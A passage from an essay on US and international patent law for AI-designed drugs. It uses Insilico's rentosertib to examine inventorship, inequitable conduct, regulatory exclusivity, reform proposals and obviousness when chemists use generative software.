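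This is a sensible system, but it may not help with rentosertib. Wang described it in August 2025, more than four years after Insilico first filed for the newer patent family, and didn't say when the company started using it. Insilico also designed the system around the Pannu factors, so a chemist's log may record many significant choices without showing that the chemist had the molecule's structure in mind.

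IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) describes the same weakness in AI projects generally. The records show plenty of human activity, but not which person conceived the invention. Section 256 then can't be used to correct the patent, even if a human inventor exists, because nobody knows whom to name.

Steptoe expects that when a court finally addresses the issue, it will "find the record ready". That seems optimistic, since the published record leaves out how Insilico arrived at rentosertib's exact structure. If the old software logs no longer exist, their absence would ordinarily hurt the manufacturer, which has to prove its case. But it would hurt Insilico if the company had destroyed the logs when it had reason to expect a lawsuit.

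### Inequitable conduct

One accusation in Westlaw's hypothetical lawsuit is inequitable conduct, which means deliberately misleading the Patent Office. If a court finds inequitable conduct, every claim in the patent becomes unenforceable, and sometimes related patents do too. Correcting the inventors' names afterwards does not make the patent enforceable again.

Accused infringers used to make this allegation so often that the Federal Circuit made it much harder to prove in *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011). The challenger must show, again by clear and convincing evidence, that the applicant withheld or misstated something material, which normally means that the Office would not have granted the claim if it had known the truth. The challenger must also show that somebody involved in the application knew the information was material and decided to deceive the Office. Gross carelessness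 is not enough. A court may infer intent from circumstances, but only if deceit is the single most reasonable explanation.

Leaving AI out of a patent falls well short of this. When Insilico applied for the '197 patent in February 2022, no rule specifically required applicants to mention AI, and none does now. The scientists could honestly have believed that designing a drug with their company's software made them the drug's inventors, and an honest mistake about unsettled law is not deceit. Their 2024 journal article also counts against an intent to deceive.

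The declarations that inventors sign are riskier than the silence. Each inventor must state that they believe they are an original inventor of the claimed invention. If a scientist emailed that nobody on the team thought of the structure, and a manager replied that the patent should list five people anyway, anyone who signed while believing the scientist would be making a knowingly false statement. Under *Therasense*, an unmistakably false sworn statement counts as material without further proof. Westlaw's warning applies to companies that know a molecule came from AI and name people regardless. Nothing Insilico has published suggests that it did this.

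A patent owner with doubts can use a procedure called supplemental examination to ask the Patent Office to consider omitted information before any lawsuit begins. This usually prevents a court from later treating the omission as inequitable conduct. But the owner has to submit the information in writing, so if Insilico used the procedure, it would give challengers an official account of what its software did.

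### What protection could survive

If the only problem were that no human conceived rentosertib itself, Insilico would probably lose only claim 5 of the '197 patent, because an owner can give up one claim and keep the rest. Insilico could still rely on any broader claims that its scientists did conceive.

Insilico could also patent later work. Westlaw recommends claims to combinations with other drugs, formulations, doses, treatment schedules and the choice of patients most likely to respond. People usually make these decisions during development, so it is easier to identify a human inventor. Rentosertib's trials could lead to claims on a particular tablet or dosing schedule, for example. But these claims must be new and non-obvious in light of everything already public, including Insilico's own patents and papers. They are also easier to avoid, since a generic manufacturer can often use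 a different tablet formulation, though it would struggle to avoid a valid patent on the only approved way of treating the disease.

Westlaw's other suggestion, that researchers modify an AI-generated molecule and patent the new version, is less convincing. The features the AI supplied could make the new version non-obvious, and the modification would give it a human inventor. This works best while the original molecule is secret, but a challenger could then object that the researchers conceived only the modification and took the rest from software. Once the original is public, the researchers can use it like any other known compound, but the modification has to be non-obvious by itself.

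The FDA protects a newly approved drug from copies for a set time, called regulatory exclusivity, whoever or whatever designed it. A new compound generally gets five years before a generic company can apply to copy it, or four if the company challenges a patent. A drug for a rare disease gets seven years in which the FDA can't approve the same drug from another company for that disease. The FDA gave rentosertib orphan status, the designation for rare-disease drugs, in 2023.

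If approval came in 2030, the seven years would end in 2037. The '197 patent should last until 2041 or 2042 without an extension, so if Insilico lost claim 5, it could face generic competition four or five years sooner. If the '160 patent's claims to the wider family survived, they would protect the drug until 2040, and Insilico would lose only a year or two.

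## Proposals to change the rule on naming inventors

To patent an AI-designed molecule, a company must name people as the inventors, but a court may invalidate the patent if those people did not conceive the molecule. Legal scholars have proposed several solutions, and which one makes sense depends on the purpose of naming inventors.

### What an inventor's name is for

Being named on a patent gives a person credit. The Paris Convention, the main international patent treaty, gives inventors a right to be mentioned in the patent, and scientists list patents on their CVs much as they list papers. Software gains nothing from credit. Its maker does, but Insilico can praise its platform in a press release, as it did when rentosertib entered Phase 3. A better argument about credit is that naming people who contributed little diminishes the credit of those who contributed a lot. That is a reason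 to leave those people off, which can be done without naming the software.

The name also shows where ownership began. An AI's name would be no use here, because software has no rights to sign over.

The prospect of a valid patent encourages a company to invest, whoever is named as the inventor. But naming an AI would tell the public something that patents now leave out. Rai, the Duke law professor who studied AI drug companies' patents, found that only four of 135 on molecules and other research results mentioned AI. Still, listing "Chemistry42" among the inventors would show only that the software took part. A paragraph in the specification about what it did would be more useful.

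Inventors are also responsible for what they sign. In *The recognition pathway*, Bahebe and Li (2026) ask who would sign the declaration, meet the duty of disclosure and take responsibility for a false statement if the inventor were a machine. The owner could do all of this, but then naming the machine as inventor would add nothing to accountability.

The table shows how each proposal might change a patent like the '197 patent, whose claim 5 appears to cover only rentosertib. Congress might apply a new rule only to new applications, as it did when it redefined novelty in 2011, so the change might not help Insilico's existing patents. A court decision about what conception means would affect those patents.

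| Proposal | Inventors on the front page | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present rule | The people named now | Insilico, through those people |
| Let owners file without inventors | None | Insilico, directly |
| Name the AI | Chemistry42, alone or beside people | Insilico, under a new ownership rule |
| Acknowledge the AI in a note | The people named now, with a note about Chemistry42 | Insilico, through those people |
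| Count recognition as invention | Whoever judged and tested the structure | Insilico, through those people |
| Deny a patent if no human conceived the molecule | No claim to the molecule | Nobody |

### Keeping the present rule

The easiest option is to leave the statute alone and keep treating AI as a tool. The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the actual inventors, so companies get their patents and examiners don't have to reconstruct months of work with software. Congress would be solving a problem that no court has yet faced if it changed the statute now.

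A drug patent lasts for 20 years, but the Patent Office replaced its 2024 guidance in less than two. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) advises companies to prepare each application to hold up under both the current guidance and whatever replaces it. In *IP at a Crossroads* (2026), Coke Morgan Stewart, a former acting director of the Patent Office, similarly complains that patent rules can change with each administration, while those set by Congress are more durable. Stewart was talking mainly about procedures for challenging patents, but the inventorship guidance can change in the same way.

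Congress could make the present rule safer by adding one sentence to the law. Goldstein and Holman, the lawyers who criticised the tool label, considered an amendment under which an uncorrected error in naming inventors could not invalidate a patent claim conceived wholly or partly by AI. The law already treats another requirement similarly: applicants must describe the best way they know of carrying out their invention, but since 2011 courts have been unable to invalidate a patent for failure to do so.

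Goldstein and Holman rejected the idea because it would tempt people who were not inventors to exaggerate what they did, and it probably would. Their draft wording would also stop courts from holding the patent claim unenforceable on this ground, which might weaken the main penalty for lying. Even so, the idea is the smallest change that would remove the risk to companies like Insilico, and a narrower version could keep the penalty for deliberate deceit.

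### Letting owners file without naming inventors

Goldstein and Holman would rather have patents with no inventors' names. US law already lets a company apply in its own name if the inventors have transferred their rights to it or must do so, but the company still has to say who they are. The two lawyers propose three main changes:

- In the definitions of "inventor" and "joint inventor" in section 100, "inventive entity" would replace "individual".
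- Congress would repeal section 115, which requires applicants to name the inventors and inventors to sign an oath or declaration, and remove the matching oath requirement for joint inventors.
- Section 118 would let any "legal or equitable owner" of an invention apply for the patent, even if no human had transferred it.

A patent could then no longer fail for naming the wrong people, and nobody would have a reason to pass off a program's idea as a chemist's. The public would still get a full description of the invention and know who owned it.

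The proposal does not explain how anyone comes to own a molecule that software conceived. This hardly matters for rentosertib, since Insilico built the software, employed the scientists and paid for the work. But if a drug company rents Chemistry42 and gives it data that a university collected, the software's maker, its user and the university could each claim the result. A contract would normally settle this, but Congress would need a default rule for cases where the contract is missing or badly written. The UK Supreme Court has refused to treat an invention as the property of whoever owns the machine. Giving the invention to whoever used the software would be a reasonable default, and it would suit most of the industry's existing contracts.

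If US law stopped requiring patent applicants to name inventors, disputes over who invented something would continue. Section 102, for example, gives inventors a year to apply after publishing their own work, so a court would sometimes still have to decide whose work it was. The proposal would also take credit away from chemists who did design their molecules, unless the law let owners name people voluntarily. Insilico would still have to name people when it applied in Europe, China or Japan.

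The proposals also raise a constitutional question, because the Constitution lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "inventors". Goldstein and Holman note that it does not say inventors must be human, and that the federal appeals courts based their decisions against Thaler on statutes. They acknowledge that James Madison, defending the clause in *The Federalist*, wrote of the claims of "individuals", though he would not have had software in mind.

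Rai is more doubtful, at least about naming machines as inventors, because the present Supreme Court gives history so much weight. Rai also discusses a suggestion by the legal scholars David Schwartz and Max Rogers based on old English "patents of importation", which the Crown granted to people who brought an invention into the country without having devised it. By analogy, Congress could treat the person who brings an invention out of a machine as its inventor. But Schwartz and Rogers found the historical evidence ambiguous. If Congress dropped the requirement for a human inventor, the first valuable patent under the new law would probably face a constitutional challenge, so the reform would replace one uncertainty with another for some years.

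### Naming or acknowledging the AI

Abbott, who represented Thaler, wants the law to recognise the AI as the inventor and give the patent to a person or company. Britain consulted on similar ideas in 2021. Boult Wade Tennant's *AI inventorship in the UK* says the options included defining the inventor as the human responsible for the AI and formally recognising named AI inventors. In 2022 the government decided against any change. Its *Artificial Intelligence and IP* explained that most respondents thought AI was not yet advanced enough to invent without human intervention, a reason that is much weaker now.

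The main advantage of naming the AI is that companies could tell the truth about how they found a molecule. But it is hard to say which software to name. For rentosertib, Insilico ranked the target with one product and then ran 30 generative models inside another. If a client had rented Chemistry42, the client's patent would carry a supplier's brand name. Rich and Borella warn that if one country made this change alone, its applicants could also lose their earlier filing dates in the United States.

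Adding a note about the AI avoids most of these problems, since people remain the inventors and the owners get their rights in the usual way. Germany has accepted such a note. According to Mishcon de Reya, Britain refused a form on which Thaler named himself but added that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously. An applicant who wants to mention the software therefore must not deny that a person was the inventor.

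Few American companies are likely to volunteer such a note. According to Rai, five AI drug developers, including Atomwise and Relay Therapeutics, opposed having to disclose AI's role when the Patent Office asked about it. They argued that the way someone makes an invention should not count against it, and that an examiner who knew how it was made might find it obvious in hindsight. Two former directors of the Office, Andrei Iancu and David Kappos, objected that researchers refine their prompts many times and would waste effort recording every step.

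Rai's proposed safe harbour is meant to change the incentive. An applicant would briefly describe the work, and if the description showed enough human involvement, the examiner would state on the record that the application named the correct inventors. Courts would then protect the patent from later challenges on that point. Rai thinks the two pages on methods in Insilico's *Nature Biotechnology* paper would have been enough.

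A safe harbour on those terms seems too generous, since it would protect the patent without establishing who or what worked out rentosertib's final structure, which the paper leaves open. A better version would require the applicant to say whether the claimed structure first appeared in a person's notes or in the software's output. That takes one sentence, so companies could hardly call it burdensome. But they would disclose that the structure came from the software only if they could do so without losing the patent, so the safe harbour also needs a rule about what people must do after the software has produced the structure.

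### Counting recognition as invention

Bahebe and Li, of the law school at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China, offer such a rule. They begin with OpenCRISPR-1, a gene editor that uses a protein to cut DNA at a chosen place. Profluent Bio announced it in April 2024. The company trained language models on more than 26 trillion letters of genetic sequence, mostly from microbes, and the models produced a protein that differs from the standard one, SpCas9, by 403 amino acids. In human cells it edited about as efficiently as natural systems and made 95% fewer cuts in the wrong places. People selected, made and tested the protein, but no one had thought of its sequence.

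To qualify as an inventor under Bahebe and Li's proposal, a researcher would have to recognise that an unexpected AI output was useful and new, confirm this by experiment, and turn it into a definite idea of the invention. The researcher would have to exercise judgement that determined what the patent claims, for example by realising that a surprising result was a real effect and not an error in the model. Passively accepting the software's top-ranked result or running routine screens would not count.

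Bahebe and Li also want evidence recorded during the work. For each round of experiments, researchers would record the standard a candidate had to meet, why a result led them to revise the model, and how the model changed. They would also write a memo explaining the final choice and swear that the records reflected their thinking. This would give a court far more evidence than a list of names does. Bahebe and Li accept that the cost could be prohibitive for treatments with very few patients.

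Their proposal describes modern drug research better than the traditional picture of a chemist who has the whole molecule in mind before anyone makes it. The Swiss ruling on DABUS also gives it some legal support.

Bahebe and Li argue that US law could adopt the proposal without a new statute, because an experiment can turn an AI's suggestion into a person's definite idea. But they also write that when AI produces an unforeseen variant and people discover its value by testing, the AI created the definite idea, and the human contribution is "recognition, not conception". If so, their approach conflicts with the requirement that an inventor conceive the invention. US precedents on testing someone else's compound support the same conclusion. The Supreme Court or Congress would probably have to make the change.

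The other worry is that almost anyone could qualify as an inventor under the proposed test. Someone who inherits a generative model, changes none of its settings and judges well which outputs are surprising may qualify. That may be fair if the judgement is difficult, but courts would have little to guide them in deciding how difficult it must be.

Insilico's scientists would have a good case under this rule, because they chose rentosertib after extensive tests. One difficulty is that the rule covers outputs people did not anticipate, and rentosertib binds TNIK much as the scientists had asked. They may not have anticipated its exact structure, though, and a court could treat that as enough. The names on the patent might change, because Zhavoronkov and the others would each need to have made some of the decisive judgements. Insilico would need records from before February 2021 to prove that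 they had.

### Denying patents to inventions that no human conceived

Some inventions might not need patents. If software makes it cheap to design a molecule, most of the remaining cost is in proving that the molecule is safe and works. Regulatory exclusivity rewards that work directly. It begins at approval, so a slow trial doesn't shorten it the way it shortens the time a patent protects a drug on the market.

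Rai expects this kind of exclusivity to become more useful than patents if AI can eventually do reliable science without people. Other scholars have suggested prizes, tax credits, or a special patent for a company that commits to bringing an unpatented invention to market. Rai does not think patents are dispensable yet, and five years of exclusivity would be a poor substitute for them for ordinary drugs. During that time a competitor can still seek approval by running its own trials, though few would pay for them. In Westlaw's hypothetical case, a generic manufacturer challenges the patent about a year before the drug's exclusivity ends, when the patent starts to matter most.

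Rentosertib would be hurt less than most drugs because it should qualify for the longer exclusivity period for rare diseases, unlike a drug for diabetes or high blood pressure. Congress could lengthen the five-year period, and it already gives biological drugs such as antibodies 12 years.

A policy that denied patents only to inventions without a human inventor would also leave companies tempted to name someone who invented nothing. If two firms ran the same program on the same target and one falsely named a chemist as the inventor, that firm could keep competitors out for years longer than the one that told the truth. Longer exclusivity for every new drug, whether or not a human invented it, would reduce this temptation.

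### Evidence about incentives

Goldstein and Holman predict that if the law doesn't change, companies will keep more research secret, investors will put less money into drugs, and other countries may overtake the United States. There is good evidence that patents affect drug development in general, but these predictions are untested.

Rai cites several of the general studies. In 2015 Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that companies favour drugs for late-stage cancers over drugs for early stages or prevention. Trials of early-stage and preventive drugs take longer, which leaves less time on the patent. Roin had earlier collected interviews and other accounts of companies dropping promising molecules because they could not get strong patents on them. Joan Farre-Mensa and colleagues concluded in 2020 that getting a patent helps a start-up raise venture capital. These studies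 suggest that investors would care if courts began to strike down patents on AI-designed drugs.

None of these studies measures the effect of doubt about inventorship, which creates a risk of losing a patent rather than the certainty of having none. So far, the doubt has not stopped investment. A 2024 review that Rai cites counted 67 ongoing clinical trials of drugs from companies that rely heavily on AI, and Insilico began its Phase 3 trial with the question unresolved. This is weak evidence that the risk is harmless, because companies may expect their claims of human inventorship to survive a challenge, and one successful challenge could quickly change that expectation.

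The prediction about secrecy is least convincing for drugs. Goldstein and Holman concede that companies have to disclose information to the FDA, and the present rules already let companies keep their methods secret. Bahebe and Li similarly predict that companies will move their research to countries with easier rules, but they acknowledge that there is little evidence of this happening.

### Obviousness when every chemist has the software

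None of the proposals about names would address the other threat that AI poses to drug patents, which is that it could make more inventions obvious. Under section 103, an invention must not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, given what was already public when the owner applied. Manatt's *U.S. Patent Office Updates Guidance on Obviousness but Sidesteps Use of AI* sets out the Supreme Court's method, which is to establish what was already known, how the claimed invention differs from it, and how much skill an ordinary practitioner has. If every practitioner has a program that designs drugs, the ordinary level of skill rises.

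To decide whether a new compound is obvious, courts usually ask whether a chemist would have had a reason to pick a particular known compound and change it into the new one, with a reasonable expectation of success. Whether software makes a molecule obvious depends mainly on whether it would lead an ordinary user to that molecule. Being able to generate the molecule is not enough, since a good program can generate millions. If ten chemists gave a standard program the published structure of TNIK and eight of them found the same compound near the top of the list, it would be hard to call that compound inventive. If they got ten different promising compounds, the software alone would not make any of them obvious.

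Abbott has proposed going further and replacing the ordinary chemist in the test with a machine. Bahebe and Li object that this would leave many useful inventions unprotected. Human designs could not be patented if a machine could have found them, nor could machine designs, because they lack a human inventor. This is a serious problem if Congress adopts the machine standard but keeps the present rule on inventors, though Abbott wants to change both. Bahebe and Li also argue that machines lack a skilled researcher's judgement, but this is a poor basis for a lasting rule when machines are improving so fast.

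They propose weighing five factors instead:

1. Whether the AI was a general product or one built for the problem.
2. How well defined the problem was.
3. Whether the possible solutions were few enough to search.
4. How much skilled judgement people exercised.
5. Whether earlier publications suggested using AI for this problem.

For rentosertib, these factors conflict. Chemistry42 was a general product, TNIK's structure was public, and Insilico had already published its use of a generative model to design drugs against another kinase, all of which favour obviousness. Against it, the number of possible molecules was enormous and the scientists made several skilled choices. The test also has a legal weakness. Section 103 forbids courts to deny a patent because of how the invention was made, and two of the factors, the type of AI and the quality of the human judgement, partly concern how it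 was made.

Rentosertib is probably safe from this threat. Insilico first filed for the newer patent family in February 2021, when few chemists had anything like Chemistry42, and a court should not count software that became common later. A company that designs a molecule today is more exposed, and its two defences may conflict. To protect its inventors, it will want to call the software an ordinary tool, but the more ordinary the tool, the easier it is to argue that any chemist would have found the molecule with it. The company's best answer is that finding the molecule depended on its own data or expertise. Rai points out that an opponent cannot use such private knowledge to show that an invention was obvious, provided the company applies for the patent before using that knowledge to market the product.

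Software could also make molecules unpatentable if someone used it to generate and publish millions of structures, because a company that later tested one of them might find that it was no longer new. Rai would count an earlier publication against a patent only if it identified a specific and scientifically plausible use for the structure. This would protect companies that do the testing, although software can also generate plausible uses.

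So far, the Patent Office has kept the traditional standard for a skilled person. Vorys' *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* reports that officials said the Office's own AI tools are based on a conventional skilled person without a wide-ranging AI tool, and that the Office was watching the case law.

### Bills and consultations

In the United States, no bill on AI inventors seems close to passing, though the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026) notes that committees of both chambers of Congress have taken an interest in AI and patents. *119th Congress — IP Legislation Overview* (2026), a list kept by IPO, an association of patent owners, begins with two bills on other subjects. The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which had a Senate hearing in July 2026, is about which kinds of discovery anyone can patent, and the PREVAIL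 Act is about challenges to patents at the Patent Office. In November, Stewart likewise listed eligibility, challenges and remedies as the matters for Congress to settle. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Britain has not reopened the question since its 2022 decision, and its later consultation on AI was about copyright. The European Union could not change the rule for European patents on its own, because the rule comes from the European Patent Convention, a treaty whose members include countries outside the EU, such as Britain and Switzerland. The European Patent Office upheld another refusal of an AI inventor in February 2026, according to Drug Discovery News. China has moved to make its rule more explicit. Bahebe and Li report that its examination guidelines, which it amended in 2025, require human inventors and forbid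 applicants to list an AI system as one. Bahebe and Li found little published evidence of how Chinese examiners decide whether a person has contributed enough to be named as an inventor.

Japan is examining the question most openly. According to AIPPI's *AI as an Inventor of Patents?*, the government used its 2025 intellectual property programme to ask an expert committee on patents for conclusions about AI inventions. The committee plans to study the effects of legally recognising generative AI as an inventor. It may find obviousness a harder problem than inventorship. In *Japan's AI inventorship bar leaves inventive step issues unsettled*, Sekiguchi (2025) expects the standard of the skilled person to determine how much human ingenuity still counts once AI is part of everyday research.
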